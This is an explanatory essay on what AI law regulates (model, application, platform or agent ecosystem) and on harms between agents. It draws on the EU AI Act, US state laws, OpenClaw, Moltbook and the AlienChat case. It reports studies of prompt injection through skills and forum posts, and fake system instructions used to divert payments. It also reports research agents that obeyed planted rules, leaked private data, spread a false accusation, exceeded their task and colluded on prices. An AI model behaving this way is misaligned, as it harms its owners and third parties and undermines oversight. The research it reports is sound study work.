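# What AI law regulates: the model, the application, the platform or the agent ecosystem

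## What a law regulates when it regulates AI

AI regulation is the set of legal rules on how companies, public bodies and individuals develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Its best-known statute is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. China has its Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services. Courts also apply much older law, including criminal law and copyright, to AI products.

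Anyone who drafts or applies such a rule must decide what it regulates. This is fairly easy for a car, which is a single vehicle with one manufacturer and a chassis number. An AI product may combine a model that one company trained, software that volunteers wrote, instructions that a customer added and tools that strangers published. It may also exchange messages with other products of the same kind. Lawmakers can target the trained model, the company behind it, the application people use, the online platform where AI programs interact, or the whole population of programs that affect one another. Their choice is the *regulated unit*, the thing whose properties determine whether a legal duty applies and which someone must then assess under that duty.

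### Four questions in one

People who ask what a law regulates are usually asking four questions. The first is what makes the duty apply (the *trigger*), such as the amount of computing used to train a model, a company's revenue, a product's purpose or its number of users. The second is who must comply (the *duty-holder*). The third is what the duty-holder must examine, and the fourth is whether it must do so before release, continuously during use, or only after something has gone wrong.

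A law can use one thing to decide which companies it covers and another to decide what they must examine. If it covers companies based on revenue but requires them to examine their models, two identical models are treated differently when only one belongs to a company above the revenue threshold.

The AI Act shows how the four answers fit together. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system counts as high-risk if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, including access to education. Software that ranks university applicants is one example. The main duties fall on its provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, but the university also has duties as deployer. The provider must assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it. (EU legislators have postponed these high-risk duties to December 2,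 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.) A separate set of rules covers the general-purpose model on which the software is built, and those duties fall on the model's provider.

Now suppose the same firm sells nearly the same code as an all-purpose office assistant. The software no longer has the purpose that made it high-risk. This matters for AI agents, which tend to be general assistants. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

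A remedy can leave a problem in place if it applies to something other than the problem's source. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the way its maker, OpenAI, had collected and processed personal data to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures to it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the restrictions applied to the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, where the disclosures could not affect it.

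### The layers of a working agent

An *agent* is a model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools, observe the results and repeat. Suppose an owner asks an agent to buy a used bicycle. Several layers of technology have to work together before the agent can pay, and different people control them.

The *model*, the trained network itself, is the bottom layer. It takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a web page or pay a seller on its own. The company that trained the model controls it as long as it runs on the company's own computers. Once the company publishes the network's parameters, anyone with a copy can alter it.

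Ordinary software surrounds the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into an action ("open this listing"), carries it out and feeds the result back as new input. It may also stop at checkpoints for a human to approve the next step. The scaffold supplies memory and access to particular services. The surrounding software usually also holds the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types. The application's developer controls this software. If it is open source, its maintainers share control with the owner who installs and configures it.

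The next part is the agent's tools, such as a browser, a payment service or a price database. Third parties write many of them and can change them without the agent's owner noticing.

If the bicycle's seller uses an agent too, the two agents may meet on a *platform*, a service that hosts, lists or connects agents or tools made by others. Its operator decides who may join, what the agents see and what records remain. Many platforms rely on shared protocols, which are common message formats, and registries, which are directories through which agents find tools and one another. Control is weakest at this level. A protocol's maintainer may be a foundation, a standards committee or a single firm whose format everyone else copied.

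An *application* is the bundle that somebody offers or uses for some purpose, normally a model with its software and tools, so it is not a further layer. It corresponds roughly to an "AI system" in the AI Act.

How much an organisation can control depends on who else operates in the same environment. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole environment alone. In the third, agents operate in open environments on the public internet, where there is no central authority and many of the available controls belong to parties other than the organisation that deployed the agent.

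### OpenClaw and Moltbook

With OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, control over a single agent can be spread across many parties. According to the developer site AI Engineer, users connect it to a hosted or local model of their choice, store its state on their own machines and extend it with plugins and "skills" (reusable procedures). Many skills come from ClawHub, a public exchange. Peter Steinberger, who began OpenClaw as a weekend project in 2025, announced on the blog steipete in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation.

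That foundation now exists as a US nonprofit. In its July 2026 launch announcement, OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new agents a week and listed OpenAI among its major donors. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. The foundation also convenes councils on agent identity and evaluation, which gives it a role in the layer of shared standards. Version 2.0 was out by September and changed memory, skills, plugins, security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

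Much the same software can have a clear provider in one setting and hardly any in another. A lawmaker deciding who should bear the legal duties for OpenClaw has several candidates, none of them very good. The foundation publishes the code under a permissive licence but does not run the agents. The model's developer may not know that OpenClaw is calling its model. The owner runs everything but may never have written a line of code. Microsoft, however, builds a commercial product, Scout, on the same open-source technology, with its own security controls, and Microsoft is the obvious company to hold responsible for it.

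Moltbook belongs to the platform layer. It is a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote, while humans may only read. Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026. In theory it admitted only verified agents running through OpenClaw, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. At first it had no way to check that a poster was an agent. That made it close to a pure case of an *open agent platform*, which agents can join without the operator having built or vetted them.

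Moltbook's best-known failure was a database that lacked a basic access restriction. Neowin's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the social media platform for AI agents* reports that this exposed more than 1.5 million API keys, the credentials agents use to identify themselves to the service. Testing the models on the forum would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the platform's database.

The platform's size is uncertain. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The agent count is roughly an eighth of the number of exposed keys, but the two figures measure different things. The drafters of a law triggered by a number of users would therefore have to say whether a dormant agent counts, and whether an owner with fifty agents is one user or fifty.

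Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, the Associated Press reported in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The forum is still running. Meta seems to have been attracted more by the directory of agents than by their conversations. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive on the value of a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further and described a planned network of billions of Meta's own Muse agents working together. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) notes that it remains unclear what this collaboration will involve. If one company supplies both the agents and the network, a duty-holder is much easier to identify than on the original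 Moltbook.

### AlienChat: fault in the application

In China, whether people go to prison has already depended on the choice of layer. The developers of AlienChat, an app for chatting with AI companions, connected it to a foreign model instead of training their own, as Cao (2026) reported in China Daily. By the time police detained two of them in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, 3,618 chats (29%) contained obscene material, and 141 of the users had at least one such chat.

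In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years and the other to eighteen months. The court relied mainly on the system prompt. It found that by writing and revising the prompt, the developers had broken through the model's moral restrictions and made a continuous flow of obscene output possible. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that they had set up a review mechanism, but that it covered only the characters' backgrounds and not the conversations. The developers replied that their changes were meant to make the characters livelier and more emotional. The dispute on appeal was largely about causation, particularly how much the prompts had contributed to the model's output.

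The appeal ended on December 3, 2026. The higher court upheld both sentences but changed the offence from "producing" to "producing and disseminating", according to Liu's (2026) Beijing News report, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*. The prosecutors had originally charged dissemination alone. The wording matters for deciding which unit the law regulates, because "producing" fits someone who authors content through a machine, while "disseminating" fits someone who passes it on, which is closer to a platform's role.

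Writing before the appeal ruling, Sun and colleagues attributed the fault in the case to the system's developer, not the underlying model. The outcome is consistent with that reading, but it does not show that the model was sound, because the court was trying two people, not the model. If written instructions can override a model's restrictions, the model has a weakness that a legislator might reasonably want to address in the model itself. But an examination of the model alone, with its restrictions intact, could easily have missed what AlienChat's users would see.

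Before the AlienChat appeal ruling, a court in Yuyao, in eastern China, had explained the principle more fully in a similar case. Six men had removed the safety limits from an existing model and sold a service that generated more than 370,000 images, many of them obscene. They argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the commands. The court replied that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the presiding judge added that a generative model with its built-in filters is not in itself a criminal tool.

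Sometimes the user of a service, rather than its developer, has the relevant control. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports a May 2026 ruling in which a Shanghai court held an individual user liable for training and publishing image-generation models based on a cartoon character, and cleared the platform's operator.

### An invented platform

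Looking for the person in control works well when one team has built the whole system. It works less well on an open agent platform, where harm can also come from interactions between agents whose owners do not know one another. The following example uses an invented platform because Moltbook's figures are too uncertain for calculations.

It hosts 10,000 agents of 50 types, a type being one particular combination of software and instructions. They belong to 3,000 owners. All of them run on one of three underlying models, and they draw on a shared registry of 400 tools. The operator built none of the agents and vetted none of them. How much work a law creates on this platform, and for whom, depends heavily on the regulated unit:

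| Regulated unit | Number to assess | Likely duty-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | The companies that trained the models |
| Application, taken as an agent type | 50 | The developers of the types |
| Individual agent, as its owner configured it | 10,000 | The 3,000 owners |
| Tool | 400 | The tools' developers |
| Platform | 1 | The operator |
| *Agent ecosystem*: all agents that can affect one another, with what they share | 1, containing 49,995,000 possible pairs of agents | Nobody obvious |

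The options that require fewer assessments each leave something out. Three model assessments would cover the models underlying every agent on the platform but none of the system prompts, where the Shanghai court located the fault in AlienChat. Fifty assessments of types would cover the developers' original prompts but not the changes 3,000 owners later made.

The assessments also don't stay valid for long. If the three models have equal shares, an update to one of them changes about 3,300 agents at once, even if no owner and no developer of an agent type has done anything.

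## Harms that arise between agents

An operator could test all 10,000 agents on the invented platform and find nothing wrong with any of them, yet the platform could still be harmful. Tiberio Caetano, one of Reid's co-authors, made this point in a remark published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." An *agent-to-agent harm* is a harm that arises from interaction between agents and that testing each agent alone would not reveal.

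### Testing each agent alone

Both halves of the definition matter. The Moltbook database leak, for example, does not count, because it needed no contact between agents.

"Alone" also needs a limit, because a tester could otherwise script every message another agent might send, and then no harm would count as arising between agents. A workable rule is to test the agent with its real tools and instructions and a fixed script of incoming messages, some of them hostile, but with no live agent that reacts to what it does. If the harm appears under those conditions, the fault lies in the single agent.

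Pricing agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages or being told to collude. For example, two shops each buy a product for €6 and sell it for €10. Customers buy 100 a day, always from the cheaper shop, and split evenly when the prices match. In a test against a rival whose price stays at €10, an agent told to maximise profit cuts its price to €9, sells all 100 and raises its daily profit from €200 to €300. The tester sees healthy competition. But a live rival matches the cut the next day, and both shops then sell 50 at €9 and earn €150. Compared with keeping its price at €10, the agent gains €100 on the first day and loses €50 on every later day, so it is worse off by the fourth day. An agent that works this out stops cutting prices, as does its rival, and customers keep paying €10.

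A data leak described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is clearly not a harm that arises between agents. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. One researcher asked an agent called Jarvis, which belonged to someone else, for a list of recent emails and then for their contents. Jarvis returned a message containing a Social Security number and a bank account number. Another agent could have made the same requests, but a fixed script would have exposed the weakness just as well.

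The borderline case happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, each losing more than eight hours, while people repeatedly told them there was no list.

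A test of o3 alone could have caught the invented list but not the four-day search, which depended on the shared files and the other agents' responses. It makes sense to consider the two problems separately because their remedies differ. A more reliable model would invent fewer lists. Labeling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it could have ended the search sooner, whichever model had started it.

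### Six kinds of harm

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with a common goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including network effects and unequal information. Reid and colleagues also give much of their attention to what agents share: the tools and messages through which faults spread, the models that make agents react alike, and the registries that one party can fill with fake identities. The two classifications overlap, so a single incident can fall into more than one category.

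| Kind | How the harm arises | Where people have observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed coordination | Agents with a common goal misread one another | A public experiment; laboratories |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals deceive one another or exhaust a shared resource | Laboratories |
| Collusion | Agents that should compete settle on high prices | Petrol stations, with older pricing software; laboratories, with language models |
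| Spread of errors or hostile instructions | One agent's output, or a shared tool's, becomes another agent's input | Public vulnerability records; attempts on Moltbook; laboratories |
| Identical behaviour | Many agents make the same mistake or the same move at once | Financial markets, with older trading software; laboratories, with language models |
| Fake identities | One party poses as many | Possible signs on Moltbook; laboratories |

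### Failed coordination

Coordination often fails when one agent hands work to another. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a written request that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with compulsory fields would have made the booking agent ask for the missing details.

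This example is hypothetical, but the problem is common. Reid and colleagues report that *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) attributes roughly a third of the failures it examines to miscoordination.

Shapira and colleagues found odder failures. They gave each agent its own virtual machine and connected it to email and a chat server. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. While talking with another agent, Flux treated its own earlier messages as if a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. The other agent correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it. The episode lasted about six minutes.

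In another trial, a researcher who owned neither of two agents told them to answer each other's posts and add a follow-up question each time. The exchange continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Testing either agent alone against a fixed script would not have shown this, because the script would have run out of messages. The tokens cost little, though, and the researcher had set up the loop on purpose. An earlier loop had alarmed the agents' owner enough to shut one of them down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

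More worryingly, the agents went beyond the task. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up a background job with no end date to check for new messages.

### Conflict

Agents can come into conflict without any hostility, simply because they act for people who want different things, as buyers and sellers do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times, using commercial models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several smaller open models.

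They scored each purchase by a simple formula:

U = V × F − P

Here U is the customer's gain, P is the price, and V is what meeting the request is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. If the average meal costs $20, a customer who pays that price gains $20 when the meal meets the whole request and loses $20 when the restaurant lacks the parking they asked for.

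When the search tool returned only the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With ordinary search, increasing the list of results from three businesses to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Some sellers then tried to manipulate the buyers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews or text disguised as system instructions. These tactics had almost no effect on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest seller. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The results still suggest that a market's safety can depend on which models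 its participants use.

The buyers' agents also accepted the first offer to arrive in 60% to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but in their mildest result the ratio was 4.5, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A tester could find this bias with one buyer's agent and three scripted offers, so it is a single-agent fault. The agent-to-agent harm would come later, if sellers spent money on faster replies instead of better food. The experiment could not show this because its sellers did not learn between rounds.

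WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, tests outright deception between agents. Some players hide their role and the others try to identify them. Reid and colleagues report that agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent human players. The figure may reflect weak lie detection as much as skilful lying, and either would matter to an owner whose agent negotiates with strangers.

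Agents can also harm one another without deceit, by using up a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues put groups of language-model agents in charge of simulated fisheries and pastures. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Each agent gained by taking more, and one that held back would mostly have left more for the others.

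### Collusion

The pricing example above has a real counterpart in Germany, where Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations that had adopted pricing algorithms. According to Reid and colleagues, margins rose by roughly 36% where only two or three stations competed, even though the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. A margin is the gap between price and cost, so a station earning 10 cents a litre would have gone to about 13.6 cents. The algorithms were not language models, but this is probably the best evidence of an agent-to-agent harm outside the laboratory, because real customers paid the higher margins.

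The evidence of collusion between language models still comes from simulations. Bansal and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Gonczarowski, Shorrer and Fish, 2024) among studies that have demonstrated collusion. Buscemi and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4o agents play repeated games and found that the agents could develop the kind of faint signals that secret coordination would require, though such signals alone do not amount to a cartel.

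Collusion is unusual among these harms because the agents' owners benefit from it. A company has much less reason to investigate an agent that increases the company's profits than one that buys the wrong plane ticket.

### Errors and hostile instructions that spread

Language models receive both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in a web page, an email or a tool's description, and an agent that reads it may follow it. If the agent's output includes the instruction, the next agent to read that output may follow it too, and the second agent's owner may never have heard of the original source.

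Shapira and colleagues tested part of this chain. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a written "constitution" that the researcher could keep editing, and later added instructions to the document. Ash followed them, removing people from the chat server and trying to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent the document's link to another agent without being asked. Ash's obedience is a single-agent fault, but sharing the link exposed a second agent to the same researcher. The experiment does not establish that the second agent then obeyed the planted rules.

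Other attempts failed. An agent refused to publish a fake system notice meant to make readers leak information and spread a false alarm, and refused again when the researcher put the instructions in an image.

Moltbook provides evidence from actual use. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts there to plant instructions for other agents within 72 hours, 60 of which were copies of one post from a single actor. Reid and colleagues, who relay these figures, note that some posts were requests for just a vote or a follow. The count does not measure how many agents obeyed.

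Shared tools can spread a fault between agents that never exchange a message. If one of the invented platform's 400 tools starts returning hostile text, every agent that calls it is exposed. Qu and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the documentation of agent "skills" and regularly got past the safeguards of four major agent frameworks. Reid and colleagues report that public vulnerability records already contain confirmed incidents of this type. Agents increasingly write the tools, too. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of one common type of tool server in early 2025 and in 62% a year later.

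Agents can spread errors through argument alone, even though designers often have them discuss a question because they expect the group to correct individual mistakes. In a debate experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, adding one persuasive but adversarial agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer.

Contact between agents can also make them safer. A researcher asked two agents in *Agents of Chaos*, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira adopted the stricter policy. A ban on communication between agents would also have prevented that correction.

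The same pair also showed that agreement between agents can mislead. A researcher emailed both agents, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly rejected the message, but they checked the claim by asking the chat account itself, and each then treated the other's agreement as support. Shapira and colleagues point out that an impostor who had taken over the account could have given the same reassurance.

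### Identical behaviour and fake identities

A model is less likely to catch another model's errors when the two are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. An operator that uses one model to check another's work will therefore miss more errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

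Agents that behave identically can cause harm even when none of them makes a mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine consumers' agents shopping for energy or insurance. One supplier lowers its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The surge leads the supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. Each agent has done what its owner wanted, and a test of one agent would show a sensible switch to a cheaper supplier. Trading algorithms that were not language models contributed to a similar feedback loop in the 2010 flash crash. On the invented platform, all the agents that run on the same model could react to the same signal in much the same way.

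Security researchers call it a *Sybil attack* when one party uses fake identities to look like many. A seller with four reviews, one of them a complaint, has a complaint rate of 25%. If the seller's owner registers 96 more identities and each leaves a favourable review, the rate falls to 1%, and an agent that relies on this rate will trust the seller. Each review may look normal on its own.

Cui and Du studied group decisions made through debate, where an attacker controlled a minority of the agents. They found that confident arguments from that minority could sway the other agents towards the attacker's answer.

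The number of accounts on an agent platform may be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. The security company Wiz traced Moltbook's more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents each. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities. The average alone does not prove deceit, because an owner may openly run many agents. Still, a thousand agents endorsing a product on such a platform could represent a dozen people.

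Impersonating one trusted person can be enough to make an agent spread a false accusation. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed a display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash noticed the trick in a channel where the two had already talked, but accepted the false identity in a new private channel. In a later trial, the false owner reported an invented emergency and accused a named person of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its full contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post. Testing Ash with a scripted message would have revealed the weakness. It would have led to a harm between agents if other agents had trusted Ash and acted on the accusation.

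### Why recorded cases are rare

Most companies have given their agents few chances to harm one another. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in retail, insurance, finance and other sectors, and found that by mid-2026 organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Agents that dealt with customers usually passed work along in fixed stages, often with only one active at a time. This is changing as outside consumer agents, such as OpenClaw, start to appear as customers of services that companies designed and tested for people.

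Poor reporting also hides some cases. Public incident databases mostly record harms that have already attracted attention, while companies discover subtler failures internally and seldom publish them. The databases therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents harm one another. *Agents of Chaos* doesn't provide a rate either, because it looked for failures and did not document every attempt that failed to produce one.

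Some of the gravest possible harms remain theoretical. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of specialised agents could together acquire a dangerous capability that none of its members has. The experimental support for this is indirect. Ashery and colleagues found that populations of language-model agents can settle on common conventions, and develop strong collective biases, without central direction. A common convention is very different from a dangerous capability, but the result shows that a group can acquire a property that no one gave to any of its members. Reid and colleagues discuss another possibility, that agents could gain control of the registries and reputation systems that other agents rely on, which they say nobody has yet observed at scale.

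## The model and its developer as the regulated unit

Laws on the most advanced AI mostly apply to trained models and the companies that train them. These companies are few, so a regulator can supervise them more easily than thousands of agent owners. Correcting a fault in a model also corrects it in every agent that runs on that model. Deciding which models or companies to cover is the hard part. The EU decides by the amount of computing used to train a model. Three US states consider both that amount and the developer's revenue, and some scholars would look only at the company.

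### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other systems. The definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces, has no numerical threshold. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before placing them on the market.

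Developers can't easily tell from this definition whether their models count, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a threshold for training computation. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that a draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The test is only indicative. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model above the threshold falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech, while a smaller model may fall inside it if it handles many tasks well. Shortly before the rules took effect in August 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201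 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on July 27, 2026, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

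The Commission has so far kept the 10^25 threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update it, explore capability-based tests and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

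Developers who build agents on someone else's model rarely become model providers themselves. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modification has to change the model significantly, and that the guidelines' rough test is whether it used more than a third of the original training compute. Writing a system prompt uses no training compute, so the 50 agent types on the invented platform would probably not add any model providers to the three who trained the underlying models.

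Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

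### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the third chapter first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and how much risk it will accept. Before it releases a model, it must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them or hold the model back. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, and under the Code, at least 20 working days is a suitable period for most evaluations. The company describes all this in a report for the AI Office.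 After release, it must keep monitoring the model, report serious incidents and reassess its framework at least once a year.

The company chooses its own standard for acceptable risk, which is a weakness. But it must justify the standard, leave a safety margin and, for the most serious risks, define measurable capability levels that require stronger safeguards.

Some of these duties are triggered by the model but regulate how its developer runs its business. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on a provider's internal organisation. A provider must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is adequate. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

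### Collusion in the Code

The Code names "colluding" with other AI systems as a tendency that can give rise to systemic risk. It also names poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems, and, separately, interactions with them. These entries appear in a list of 37 possible sources of risk. A provider does not have to run a collusion test just because collusion is on the list. It has to do the following:

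1. Compile a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk. Collusion comes in here, as one possible source.
3. Decide whether the risk is systemic. It must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.
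4. If it is systemic, write scenarios for it, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

If the provider decides at step 3 that a risk is not systemic, it has no further duties under the chapter for that risk. Four risks always go forward to step 4: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Collusion is not one of the four, but it could still matter in a scenario for one of them, for example if agents helped one another avoid being shut down.

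High prices would probably not get past step 3, although the Code mentions economic security among the interests a provider should consider. German petrol stations earned higher margins with pricing software far simpler than a language model, so a provider could reasonably argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

If a provider took collusion to step 4, its evaluation would have to suit the risk. That presumably means letting several live agents interact, though the Code doesn't explicitly require this. The Code also doesn't prescribe a remedy for an unacceptable risk. Its examples of safety measures include techniques for safer "ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents, but a provider may choose other appropriate measures.

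### Compute and revenue in three US states

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same two tests, one for training compute and one for revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. Whoever trains one is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

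California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments and regularly inform the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models they use internally.

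The revenue test was a late addition. A committee added a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators then raised it to $500 million, dropped a plan for independent audits and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers, according to a later Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The legislature must pass a new law to adopt them, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation.

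New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the original Act's compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York also gave rulemaking and enforcement powers to its Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to regulating companies rather than individual products.

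Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its definitions and thresholds are close to those of the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state does.

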